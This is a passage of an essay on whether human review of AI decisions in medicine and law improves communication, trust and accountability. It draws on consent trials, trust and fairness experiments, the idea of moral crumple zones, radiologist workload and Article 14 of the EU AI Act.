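Defenders of human communication can fairly object that empathy ratings measure manner and that most of the raters were not the patients who had asked the questions. A more direct test is to ask people questions about what they have read. In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* (2026), 341 adults read either a conventional hospital letter or one that GPT-4 had written to be accessible. The median comprehension score was 2 for the conventional letter and 4 for GPT-4's. Among 791 medical and nursing students, the medians were 3 and 4.

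This is better evidence than a rating of warmth, but it partly compares a letter written for easy reading with an ordinary one. A physician with the same instructions and enough time might have done equally well.

Several small trials have tested AI in informed consent, the process by which a patient agrees to a treatment after learning its risks, benefits and alternatives. The review *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (2026) describes a Turkish trial in which some patients could ask GPT-3 questions about coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. These patients understood the risks better than those who had the usual talk with a physician, but the two groups were equally satisfied, so a satisfaction survey alone would not have revealed the difference in understanding.

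In a Canadian trial from the same review, men considering a vasectomy talked to ChatGPT before their appointment. Clinicians judged that these men understood the procedure better, and their consultations averaged 7.7 minutes instead of 10.6. The men still saw a clinician, so the trial supports using AI to prepare patients for the consultation but doesn't support replacing the consultation with AI.

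Simplifying a text can also weaken its content. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (2026) describes a Korean study of consent forms for liver surgery. A language model shortened the sentences and improved readability, but reviewers rated the descriptions of risk lower. Models may also misjudge what readers will find difficult. In *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* (2026), researchers asked four models to answer as patients would, and all four overestimated how easily people could find information in the summaries.

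Another objection is that nearly all these comparisons used text, whereas a physician in the room can see that a patient has stopped listening. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that found video only slightly more persuasive than text, and found that careful listening didn't make video conversations more persuasive. But that research measured persuasion too, so it can't show whether a physician who sees a puzzled face gives a better explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues also accept that AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people the listener already knows and trusts.

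Breaking bad news is the hardest kind of communication to represent in a single reply or a ten-minute chat. Someone who has just heard that she has cancer may take in little else that day. She may ask the same question a week later, and the right answer may change after the next scan. Whoever talks to her has to judge how much to say at each point and remember what she already knows. Hospitals may not do this well now. A patient who sees a different doctor at each visit may have to start again each time, while an AI system could keep a record of every conversation.

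### Explaining a conclusion someone else reached

A reviewer must explain a conclusion she didn't reach, a difficulty that the person who did the analysis doesn't have. Clark expects this difficulty to grow as AI advice becomes more reliable and harder to understand. Lawyers may be tempted to justify their advice to clients by saying that the machine is smart and recommends it. He thinks this answer could be honest and even competent, but that a lawyer who gives it passes up the chance to stand behind her advice.

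One option is for the overseer to report the AI's stated reasons, which is honest if she makes clear that they are the AI's. But a language model's explanation is also generated text and may not describe what actually produced the recommendation. It can still be useful, because she can check whether the facts it mentions are true and whether they support the conclusion.

She can also give reasons that are independent of the AI's, because her examination of the case could have led her to disagree. Her reasons can still be independent if she examines the case after seeing the AI's answer, but anchoring makes this harder.

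The third possibility is that she starts from the AI's conclusion and looks for plausible reasons to support it. If the AI had recommended the opposite, she would have found equally plausible reasons for that. She may not realise she is doing this, which is another reason to record her view before she sees the AI's. Her explanation sounds like a second opinion, so the patient trusts the result more than he should.

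To give informed consent, patients need to know the likely results of each option, but not how anyone arrived at the recommendation. Surgeons can't always explain where their hunches come from, and patients have long consented to operations without knowing this. Reporting the AI's reasons is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for informed consent. Inventing reasons defeats its purpose, because the patient would be deciding based on claims that nobody has checked.

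A physician who can't follow an AI's reasoning can still give a patient its risk estimates and explain why she relies on them, if tests show that they are accurate for similar patients. A good record is less helpful when the AI only recommends operating, because that recommendation already reflects a trade-off between danger and pain or inconvenience, which the patient might make differently.

Legal advice has much the same requirement. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.2(a), which Clark quotes, a lawyer must follow the client's decisions about the aims of the case. A client can't sensibly decide whether to settle unless he knows what a trial would probably cost and what he might win.

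A lawyer writing a brief, by contrast, properly starts from the conclusion her client needs and looks for arguments to support it, because the court knows whose side she is on and her opponent will attack those arguments. If she gives her client the same kind of argument as advice, he will mistake it for her judgment.

### "Why not wait?"

Suppose a man has had one painful attack from gallstones. An AI system recommends removing his gallbladder, and his physician has studied the scan and agrees. The patient asks why he shouldn't wait.

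She could report that the system pointed to his age, the size of the stones and the earlier attack. That would tell him why he is a candidate for surgery, but not what would happen if he put it off. She could also say that gallstones only get worse. But she is inventing a reason if she hasn't checked whether this is true and would have told him that many people never have a second attack if the AI had advised waiting.

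A better answer compares the options. Suppose that among 100 similar patients who wait a year, 20 have another attack and 4 need emergency surgery. Among 100 who have the planned operation, 2 have a serious complication. She gives him these figures, tells him which symptoms mean he should go straight to hospital, and asks why he would like to wait. He says he is looking after his wife, who has had a stroke, and their daughter can take over in three months.

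The AI had compared surgery now with no surgery. If the risk is spread evenly over the year, a three-month delay carries about a 1% chance of emergency surgery, compared with 4% for the full year. He would still face the risks of the planned operation afterwards, but his wife would have someone to care for her. The physician can reasonably agree to wait and book the operation for the spring, while still thinking the AI was right that he needs it.

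A chatbot could have asked him the same question, and might do so more reliably than a physician who is running late. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* adds that patients could question such a system at home, at any hour and in their own language. But a reviewer who is there to hear about his wife can also change the plan, while a nurse or a chatbot would have to pass the news to whoever makes the decision.

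The physician could answer well only because she knew what waiting would involve. A system that gives her a recommendation and the reasons for it, but no estimates for the alternatives, leaves her unprepared when a patient asks about them, as patients naturally do. If she doesn't know the answer, she should say so and find out before he signs the consent form.

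## Trust: whether a human reviewer makes a decision acceptable, and should

A patient can understand his options and still ignore the advice because he doesn't trust its source. A human reviewer might help even if she changes nothing. The argument is that people accept a decision more readily when a person has reviewed it. This matters because treatment can't help a patient who refuses it, and a court's ruling does little if the parties defy it. Accepting the decision is also reasonable, because the reviewer's presence is evidence that it is sound.

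Greater acceptance is worth having only if the advice is good enough, because people who trust a source also follow its bad advice. Suppose right advice helps a patient as much as wrong advice harms one, and a physician's signature raises the share of patients who follow the advice from 60% to 80%. If the advice is right for 90 patients in 100, 18 more benefit and 2 more are harmed. If it is right for only 40, 8 more benefit and 12 more are harmed.

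### Medical advice under different labels

To test whether the source of advice matters by itself, researchers give everyone the same text and change only its stated author. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, did this with four short exchanges on smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. Participants read that the replies came from a physician, an AI chatbot, or a physician working with AI.

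In the first experiment, 1,050 people rated the advice as more reliable when the label named only a physician than when it named AI (*d* = 0.28) or both (*d* = 0.29). Cohen's *d*, like Hedges' *g*, measures a difference in standard deviations, and 0.28 is small. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of the "physician" version would give a higher rating than a random reader of the "AI" version about 58% of the time. Differences in perceived empathy were about as large, but the label did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand.

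The second experiment, with 1,230 people representative of the British population in age, gender and ethnicity, showed the same pattern. Participants were also less willing to follow the advice when its label mentioned AI, with or without a physician (*d* of at least 0.31), so adding a physician to the label restored none of the lost trust.

That label was true, since ChatGPT-3.5 had drafted every reply and a physician had edited each one and checked it for accuracy. The most trusted label was false, so a clinic might gain more trust by not disclosing its use of AI than by saying honestly that its physicians review AI drafts.

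Participants could also save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice. About 19% did so when the advice was labelled as coming from a physician, 19% when it was labelled as coming from AI, and 23% when it was labelled as coming from both. The differences were not statistically significant. Saving a link may show only curiosity, but it is an action, whereas the ratings were opinions about advice to someone else, on a problem the participants may never have had.

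AI can also lower people's opinion of the physician who uses it. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 adults rated a physician as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic if the physician's description mentioned AI use. The average rating for trustworthiness fell from 3.88 to 3.62 when the AI helped with diagnosis, and to 3.66 when it did only administrative work. The similar drops suggest that people weren't mainly worried about a machine making the diagnosis.

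People's trust in advice may depend more on its content than its source. Participants in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026) found advice modestly more credible when it came from a licensed nurse than when it came from AI. Whether the advice matched their intuitions mattered more, whoever gave it. Patients need little persuading to accept advice they expected, so a trusted person would be most useful when the advice is surprising, though that person's name alone may not be enough to convince them.

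### Judges, algorithms and judges with algorithms

Legal researchers more often ask whether a decision seems fair than whether it seems reliable. Work in legal psychology suggests that people obey the law partly because they see its procedures as fair, so they may be less likely to obey a court that seems unfair, even if its rulings are correct.

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) gave American participants stories in which a man is denied a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drug charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man got a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision-maker had weighed the facts. In hearings before the algorithm, the man spoke to a computer that transcribed his words.

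| Change to the procedure | First experiment (1,710 people) | Second experiment (5,086 people, bail only) |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| The reasoning is easy to follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the second experiment, participants thought an algorithm that offered a hearing and clear reasoning was about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. That comparison favors the algorithm, though, since a human judge can offer both too. A hearing raised the algorithm's rating about as much as the human's, so participants evidently didn't think talking to a machine was pointless.

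Chen and colleagues also looked at what people thought the human judge did better. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the fairness gap, and beliefs about how thoroughly the judge had considered the facts accounted for 27%. Beliefs about whether the judge understood John's perspective accounted for only 12%, and beliefs about whether John had a chance to speak accounted for 2%. People seem to prefer a human judge largely because they expect better decisions, although the stories described the human and the algorithm as equally accurate.

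These percentages depend on the untestable assumption that nothing else influenced both the beliefs and the fairness ratings. Someone who disliked the idea of a robot judge, for example, might have marked it down on every question.

The 2022 experiments did not test the arrangement that courts are most likely to use, in which a judge sees an algorithm's recommendation and makes the final decision. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested it in two experiments with 7,651 participants. This arrangement eliminated the fairness gap, even when the judge gave the recommendation minimal scrutiny. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

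According to ACLE (2025), a law and economics centre in Amsterdam that summarised an earlier version of the study, Black participants saw a smaller gap between human and robot courts in the first place. Perhaps people who expect less fairness from human judges are less reassured by having one involved.

*AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) also found that people rated AI judges as less fair than human judges, but rated humans working with AI about as fair as human judges. The study had only 264 participants across the three conditions, so it could easily have missed a small difference.

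A human reviewer therefore restored trust in the court experiments but not in the medical ones. One possible reason is that the judges may have seemed more in charge. They had the final say over a recommendation, whereas in the second medical experiment a doctor revised a chatbot's advice. Reis and colleagues mention another study in which people trusted human-AI combinations more when assured that humans would remain the decision-makers. But the medical and legal experiments also used different questions about different kinds of decision. Researchers could test whether the doctor's apparent role matters by describing the same diagnosis either as a doctor's revision of an AI's answer or as a doctor's own decision after seeing the AI's suggestion.

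### Two hospitals with the same signature

Whether a human reviewer makes people trust a decision is separate from whether she gives them a good reason to. Suppose two hospitals use the same AI to read 10,000 scans each, and both tell their patients, "A physician has signed off on your result." The AI gets 800 scans wrong at each hospital. At the careful hospital, physicians study every scan, fix 480 of the errors and introduce 92 new ones, which leaves 412. At the careless hospital, physicians sign the results without reading them, and all 800 errors remain.

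The patients have heard the same sentence, so they presumably feel the same confidence. The review can warrant that confidence at the careful hospital, where it makes results more reliable, but not at the careless one, where a patient is nearly twice as likely to have a wrong result. The signature gives patients at the careless hospital no good reason to rely on the AI, though they might have another, such as its record in tests.

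Even a careful human review is a reason to trust a decision only if it removes more errors than it adds. Otherwise, patients might appreciate their physicians' care, but that care would be a bad reason to trust the result.

The sentence is stronger evidence of a real review when more of the hospitals that use it are careful. A patient who knows that nearly all of them are can reasonably take it as such evidence, but this may not last. If reading a scan takes three minutes, the careless hospital saves 500 hours of physicians' time and loses no patients' trust. Other hospitals have a reason to copy it, and each one that does makes the sentence weaker evidence of a real review.

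Requiring honesty would only partly solve this problem, because both hospitals can truthfully say that a physician signed off on each result. A regulator could make the careless hospital disclose that its review is brief, but in the court experiments people read that the judge's review was brief and still rated the procedure as fair as a fully human one. That may not carry over to hospitals, where Reis and colleagues found that a physician's involvement reassured people much less. The amount of oversight may matter too, since *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which more human oversight of public decisions increased perceived fairness.

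### Oversight as cover for a bad system

In 2022, Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that such policies can do harm. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but the evidence suggests that they often can't. The requirement also makes the algorithm look safe, so a government agency can adopt a flawed system that it would otherwise struggle to defend, and avoid accountability when the system hurts someone.

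The experiments on errors support Green's doubts about whether people can oversee algorithms effectively, and the court experiments support his worry about appearances. Chen and colleagues themselves warn in their 2026 article that nominal oversight may legitimise seriously flawed procedures. But none of these experiments shows that agencies adopt worse systems because of oversight rules. Whether they do depends on what they would do without the rules. If an agency would abandon a flawed system unless it could point to a human reviewer, the rule does harm. If it would run the system with nobody checking, even a weak reviewer may be an improvement, provided she corrects more errors than she introduces.

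Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, build on Green's argument. They use "humanwashing" for talk of human involvement that makes an AI system look good without disclosing its drawbacks, by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how clean its products are. They object especially to the phrase "human in the loop". In engineering, a control loop runs from sensors to a controller and back to the machinery, so a person in the loop can change what the machine does. In everyday speech, keeping someone "in the loop" only means keeping them informed. When a company says that a human is in the loop, the public may therefore think that person controls the system, even if they are only told what it does.

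The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives companies a further reason to add a nominal reviewer, because some of its protections apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing". Clyde (2021) complains in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that a company can avoid these protections by setting up a review department, without reconsidering whether the system is safe to use. The burden then falls on reviewers who have little power. A content moderator at a social network, for example, sees only the posts an AI system selects for her and works through a checklist.

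Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect a human in the loop is supposed to have on decisions, and whether there is any evidence of it. If there is none, they consider humanwashing likely. This is a good test for a company that advertises human review as a safeguard against error. It is too strict if missing evidence counts as a sign of bad faith, because few organisations have measured their reviewers. A person who is there for another reason, such as to listen to the people affected, could also fail the test.

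### Making the review real

Defenders of oversight can reply that Green and Wilson have identified a problem with bad review, and that organisations can improve review and prove it. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) compares two ways to check whether a company meets the oversight requirement in the EU's AI Act. One is a checklist. An inspector might ask whether the reviewer has had training, knows that people tend to trust AI too much, and has a button to stop the system. The other is to watch reviewers at work for a set time and see whether they notice wrong outputs and correctly override them.

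The careless hospital could easily pass the checklist, because its physicians may be well trained and have a stop button on every screen even though they don't read the scans. It would fail the second kind of test if inspectors measured ordinary work and the physicians didn't start reading just because someone was watching. Inspectors could help ensure this by planting known errors among everyday cases. A hospital that published how many errors its reviewers fixed and how many they introduced would give patients a reason for trust that the careless hospital couldn't copy.

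Clyde doubts that real review is compatible with the reason companies automate. He argues that if they had enough staff to examine each decision and defend it as their own, those people could have made the decisions themselves. He is right about tasks where checking an answer takes as long as producing it. But looking up the cases cited in a legal brief is much quicker than researching and writing one, and a hospital can have its physicians review only doubtful results. A hospital that does this should say so, so that patients don't assume a physician has read every scan.

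Testing reviewers one at a time may also miss part of what makes them effective. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that professionals' ability to oversee AI depends on their relationships with colleagues, with the system's developers and with the people their decisions affect. A radiologist who used to ask a colleague about difficult scans may stop if an AI gives her confident answers. She might still do as well on a test of clear errors, but no longer have the conversations in which she learned about subtle ones.

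### The right to a hearing from a person

Even if human review never improves a decision, the person affected may be owed it. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* sets out two influential views of what courts are for. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller held that courts are distinctive because the parties take part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments for a decision in their favour. Jeremy Waldron argues that legal procedure respects people by treating them as having their own view of how a rule applies to them.

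This leads readily to the claim that a human must decide. Someone who faces a serious decision by the state should be able to argue against it to a listener who can understand the argument and change the decision because of it. If a machine only processes the words, the person hasn't really had a hearing, even if the result is accurate.

The argument depends on what counts as listening. If the listener must understand what prison would mean to the defendant, a machine may never qualify. If the listener only has to change its decision when given a good argument, and not a bad one, a machine could qualify, though a bored judge might not. People value a hearing conducted by an algorithm, but this doesn't settle whether a machine can listen, because a person can feel respected by a hearing that had no chance of affecting the outcome.

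Requiring human judges also does harm if they are less accurate than an algorithm. Suppose they make 60 mistakes in 1,000 bail decisions and an algorithm would make 40. Requiring human judges then means 20 more mistakes, some of which keep people in jail who should be at home. Anyone who defends human judges on grounds of dignity has to say how many extra mistakes they would accept for its sake, and people in jail may disagree with philosophers about the number.

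The dignity argument is strongest where people can't refuse the decision. A patient can reject medical advice and ask another doctor, but a defendant can't refuse a sentence. A sentence also expresses a community's judgment of what someone did, and Solove and Matsumi (2024) warn that when people decide with machines, their attention can shift from the moral issues to what the machine measures. Paar (2026) goes further and argues that AI judges would require a radical rethinking of the judiciary's role in a democracy. In engineering, by contrast, using a program to size a beam doesn't seem to insult the people who will work above it.

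Even at its strongest, the argument from dignity doesn't support having a reviewer who never meets the person concerned. If a judge signs an algorithm's sentence without listening to the defendant, the defendant has had no more of a hearing than he would have without the judge. If dignity requires a human reviewer, that reviewer must listen to the person and be able to change the result.

### Other grounds for trust

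People can have better evidence for trusting an AI-assisted decision than a reviewer's signature. Patients want to know how often results like theirs are wrong, and a published error rate can show this if it was measured on similar patients with the current version of the system. Someone other than the manufacturer should check the rate. An independent auditor can do this, and can also look for groups of patients who fare worse than average.

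Good evidence of accuracy may not persuade people. Participants in the robot-court experiments read that the algorithm was highly accurate and still rated it less fair. An error rate is also an average, so it can't reassure someone who suspects that the system has misunderstood their case.

Reasons for the individual decision may do more to reassure the person affected. Henning and Langenbach asked 4,250 people in Germany to judge decisions about moving an asylum seeker, allocating a nursery place and admitting a student to a master's course. Some participants read only the outcome, or the outcome and a statement that it followed "the applicable regulations". Others also read the general rule, and still others read how the rule applied to the case or what would have had to be different for another outcome. Reasons specific to the case made decisions seem fairer. They improved the perceived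 fairness of automated decisions more than that of human ones, and sometimes effectively closed the gap between the two.

Specific reasons did better than formal or abstract ones, which is encouraging because it suggests that people notice when an explanation is empty. But the researchers wrote the reasons themselves, for both the human and the automated decisions. A real system might give a specific, plausible reason that had nothing to do with how it reached the decision, and people would probably find that reassuring too. An unreliable explanation can therefore create unwarranted trust, as can the signature of a reviewer who hasn't read what they signed.

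A right of appeal gives people a different kind of trust, since they needn't believe that a decision is right if they can get a wrong one changed. Appeals work best when people know the relevant facts themselves. A mother who didn't get a nursery place knows her own address and her child's age, so she can spot a mistake about either. But a patient can't tell that the AI missed a bleed on his scan, so checks before the result goes out are worth more to him than a right of appeal. Appeals could also provide the hearing that the dignity argument calls for, if they go to a person who has the time and authority to reconsider the decision.

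### Whether the preference for a human will last

If people prefer human decision-makers because they expect them to be more accurate, the preference should weaken as evidence grows that AI is more accurate. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* draws this conclusion and suggests that the fairness gap could eventually reverse where there is a clear right answer. The gap may already have reversed in some areas. Henning and Langenbach cite studies in which people preferred automated decisions about traffic control, university admissions and law enforcement.

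Familiarity may have a similar effect. The US National Center for State Courts (NCSC, 2023) suggests that people who are used to search engines may accept AI that gathers the initial information for a judge. This is a guess, and gathering information is a much smaller role than deciding the case.

Nobody knows yet whether experience with AI will change people's preference for humans. The medical experiments from 2024 to 2026 all found this preference, but they used different scenarios and questions, so they can't show a trend. Also, nearly all the participants in the experiments described here were judging a story and could not learn whether the advice or ruling was right. A better study would follow real patients for several years and record which source they chose, how their cases turned out and whether they chose the same source again. Experience could increase trust in AI, but it could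 also reduce it, particularly if people hear more about its failures than about the many results it gets right.

People who want a human reviewer for reasons of dignity have no reason to change their minds as AI improves. A defendant who wants a judge to look at him before sending him to prison isn't making a prediction about accuracy, so an error rate can't prove him wrong. But if a patient wants a physician to sign his scan because he thinks it makes the result safer, he can be wrong, as he already is at the careless hospital.

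## Responsibility: who answers for the decision

A patient may want a physician's signature on his scan even if he knows it doesn't make the scan more accurate, because he will know whom to hold responsible if the result is wrong. But "responsible" can mean several things.

Suppose an AI tool misses a bleed on a head scan, a radiologist signs the result, and the patient suffers brain damage. People are causally responsible if something they did, or failed to do, contributed to the harm. That includes the radiologist, the engineers who trained the tool, and the manager who decided how many scans the radiologist reads a day. People are answerable if they have to explain the decision to the patient, an employer or a court. They deserve blame if they did wrong without a good excuse, and they are liable if the law makes them pay compensation.

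Legal liability, the duty to explain a decision, and blame often fall on different people. A hospital may have to pay for an employee's mistake even if its directors did nothing wrong. A radiologist who missed a bleed may have to explain how she read the scan, but she is not to blame if her explanation shows that even a very careful reader would have missed it.

### Whether a person must stand behind each decision

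The argument for making a human reviewer responsible is that an AI system can't answer for the harm it causes. It can generate an explanation on request, but it has nothing to lose if the explanation is false. On most philosophical accounts, it can't deserve blame because it isn't a moral agent. It also owns nothing, so it can't pay compensation. If people harmed by a decision should get an explanation, compensation, and someone to blame where blame is due, then a person must be responsible for each decision.

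AI also removes someone who used to share the responsibility. When a junior engineer prepared a calculation, the senior engineer who signed it could ask him why he had left out a load, and the firm could discipline him if he had been careless. Nobody can discipline an AI system, so when one does the work, the reviewer is the only person who handled the case and can answer for it.

These premises show that some person or organisation must answer for the decision, but not that it must be someone who reviewed the case. A hospital can pay compensation. Its managers can explain why they bought the system and how they tested it, and they can deserve blame if they chose badly.

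They would find it harder to explain an individual result. If nobody looked at the scan, the explanation may be that the system is right about 98% of similar scans and this patient was unlucky. The patient may reasonably want a fuller explanation, but a radiologist who looked and missed the bleed may have little to add.

### Power, knowledge and 58 seconds

It seems unfair to hold a reviewer responsible for a wrong result if she couldn't have changed it or had no way of knowing that she should. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs causal power, meaning she can change the outcome, and epistemic access, meaning she knows enough to see when and how to act. She also needs the self-control to choose an action and carry it out, and fitting intentions, meaning she wants to do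 the job properly.

On their account, an overseer is morally responsible if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and she is also effective if she has fitting intentions. A racist who oversees university admissions and overrules the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly is fully responsible for the results, but his intentions make him a bad overseer.

A radiologist who reviews 50 AI-read scans in an eight-hour day has 9.6 minutes for each. If her hospital raises the number to 500, she has 58 seconds.

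She can still reject the AI's answer, so her causal power looks unchanged, but using it takes time. If the AI is wrong in 25 of the 500 cases and each correction takes ten minutes, she spends 250 minutes on corrections and has 29 seconds for each of the other 475 scans. Her epistemic access is also much worse. In 58 seconds she can look at the region the AI has highlighted, but she probably can't compare it with an earlier scan or read the patient's notes.

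The overseer's self-control may fail too, because few people can concentrate through 500 similar decisions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing self-driving vehicles, which could be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Even her intentions may shift over a week from finding errors to clearing the queue, especially if the AI is usually right and skipping a check seems to do no harm.

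Her signature looks the same at either workload, but she is much less responsible for a missed bleed when she has 58 seconds. Whoever set the workload bears more of the responsibility, since they could have foreseen the effect and changed the workload. She may still deserve some blame for signing results she knew she hadn't checked, particularly if she could have refused without risking her job.

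The hospital could restore her 9.6 minutes per scan by having a program select 50 of the 500 scans for her to review. She could then fairly answer for those 50, but the hospital would have to answer for the 450 that no physician saw.

Read literally, the knowledge condition excuses people who never tried to find out what they needed to know. Aarons, the attorney who filed invented testimony, could easily have learned that AI makes things up, and the court punished him despite his ignorance. A fairer test would judge reviewers by what they could reasonably have found out in the time they had.

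### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame when the system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the operator, who may have had little control over the system.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water, and the reading operators used instead misled them into thinking there was too much. They shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. The managers had left a troublesome pipe in service for weeks, and the accident began when workers tried to clear it. Within two weeks, a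 front-page Los Angeles Times headline blamed the accident primarily on "human error".

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who wrongly raised the nose and stalled the plane. They raised it so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever they lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning started again. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them on other planes, but news reports focused on the pilots' confusion.

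In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software didn't recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in Volvo safety features were off because Uber's software was driving. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller et al., 2025) notes that the car first warned its safety driver 0.2 seconds before the impact, roughly the time a person takes to react. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at her phone, and criminal liability fell on her rather than on Uber.

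The operators in all three cases did make mistakes, and Elish doesn't claim otherwise. She objects that the public focused on them and overlooked the people who had designed or managed the system. She discusses how the public assigns blame and leaves legal liability aside.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine to give several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose.

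The radiologist with 500 scans a day is in a worse position than those technicians. The bleed was visible on her screen, so anyone who examines the scan afterwards can point to what she missed, but will find it much harder to see how little time she had.

### Being involved earlier

Chiodo and colleagues classify oversight arrangements by how much a person can affect the result. They use the idea of an oracle machine from computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute. An oracle machine can pause, send a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. Here the source is a person, and a question counts as real only if the person's answer can change the possible outcomes.

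| Kind of involvement | What the person can do | Example: planning a car journey |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Let the machine's result stand, or stop it | Accept or reject one route |
| Endpoint action | Make one choice that settles the result | Choose among several finished routes |
| Involved interaction | Answer a series of questions that shape the result | Decide when to leave, where to stop and which kind of route to take |

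"Trivial" is a misleading name, because someone who can only stop a wrong operation may still save a life. But a person involved earlier can do more. In theory, a machine could replace 20 yes-or-no questions with one choice at the end, but it would have to show that person over a million finished options.

Human oversight can also look more meaningful than it is. Chiodo and colleagues describe a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, in which a person nominally made the final decision but the courts treated the process as if the person had only monitored it.

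They favour involved interaction but claim it brings an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a failure and assigning responsibility for it. If a person answers questions throughout, the record shows much of how the result came about, but her contributions become so mixed with the machine's that nobody can easily tell which caused a failure. If she only approves the result at the end, her part is clear but the machine's work remains opaque.

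This is plausible for many systems, but the paper doesn't prove it from its definitions. In its model, the machine always responds to the same answers in the same way, so investigators could rerun a failed case with one of the person's answers changed and see whether the result improved. That would be harder with a language model that responds differently each time, though repeated runs could still give an estimate.

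Identifying the person who approved a result is also easier than showing that she deserves the blame for it. If she had 58 seconds to review an answer whose reasoning she could not see, a clear record of her approval could help make her a "crumple zone", someone blamed for a failure she had little control over. Chiodo and colleagues warn against using reviewers as scapegoats in this way.

### When people feel responsible

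Decision support could make people feel less responsible for their decisions, which may lead them to take less care. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather. After each video, they had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all.

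A simulated AI system greyed out actions that it classed as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. In the first nine videos, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that they were responsible for it.

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups, and the overall difference between groups was statistically significant (*p* < 0.001). They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood it less well. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly. The number of actions didn't affect how responsible participants thought the developer was. The paper's detailed results report an effect on ratings of the AI system's responsibility,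 but its abstract reports no change.

The support made decisions significantly more accurate only when it left participants a single action. This gain is unsurprising, because in the first nine videos that action was always the right one. Cutting the choice from six actions to two did not significantly improve accuracy.

People who had a choice of actions felt more responsible for the final crash, even though nobody could have prevented it. Their feeling was understandable, because they had no way of knowing that every action would fail. But it means that a company could make reviewers feel responsible by giving them several buttons, even if none would help. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and argue that they should not satisfy legal requirements for oversight.

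The participants were not trained overseers, and no real drone crashed, so the size of the effect may differ for professionals. A radiologist whose screen offers only an "approve" button is in much the same position as the participants who had only one action available. A "reject" button would give her a real choice if pressing it led to a new reading of the scan.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the text on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, the safeguards must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider, usually the developer, can build them into the system or specify measures for the deployer, such as a hospital,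 to put in place.

The provider must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated advice
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 also requires deployers to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in these rules. The power to override or stop the system corresponds to causal power and self-control, and understanding the system corresponds to epistemic access. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent, since the law mainly regulates what people do.

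No item on the list concerns time, so a hospital could meet every one and still send its radiologist 500 scans a day. A court could decide that such oversight isn't "effective", or that the hospital hasn't given her enough support, but the Act leaves this to interpretation.

These duties don't apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in listed areas such as recruitment, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

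The rules generally cover a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a hospital could use an older tool for years without these duties applying. The European Commission must also specify which of the Act's requirements may be limited for some high-risk products, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The duties for those products could therefore still change.

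### Who else could pay

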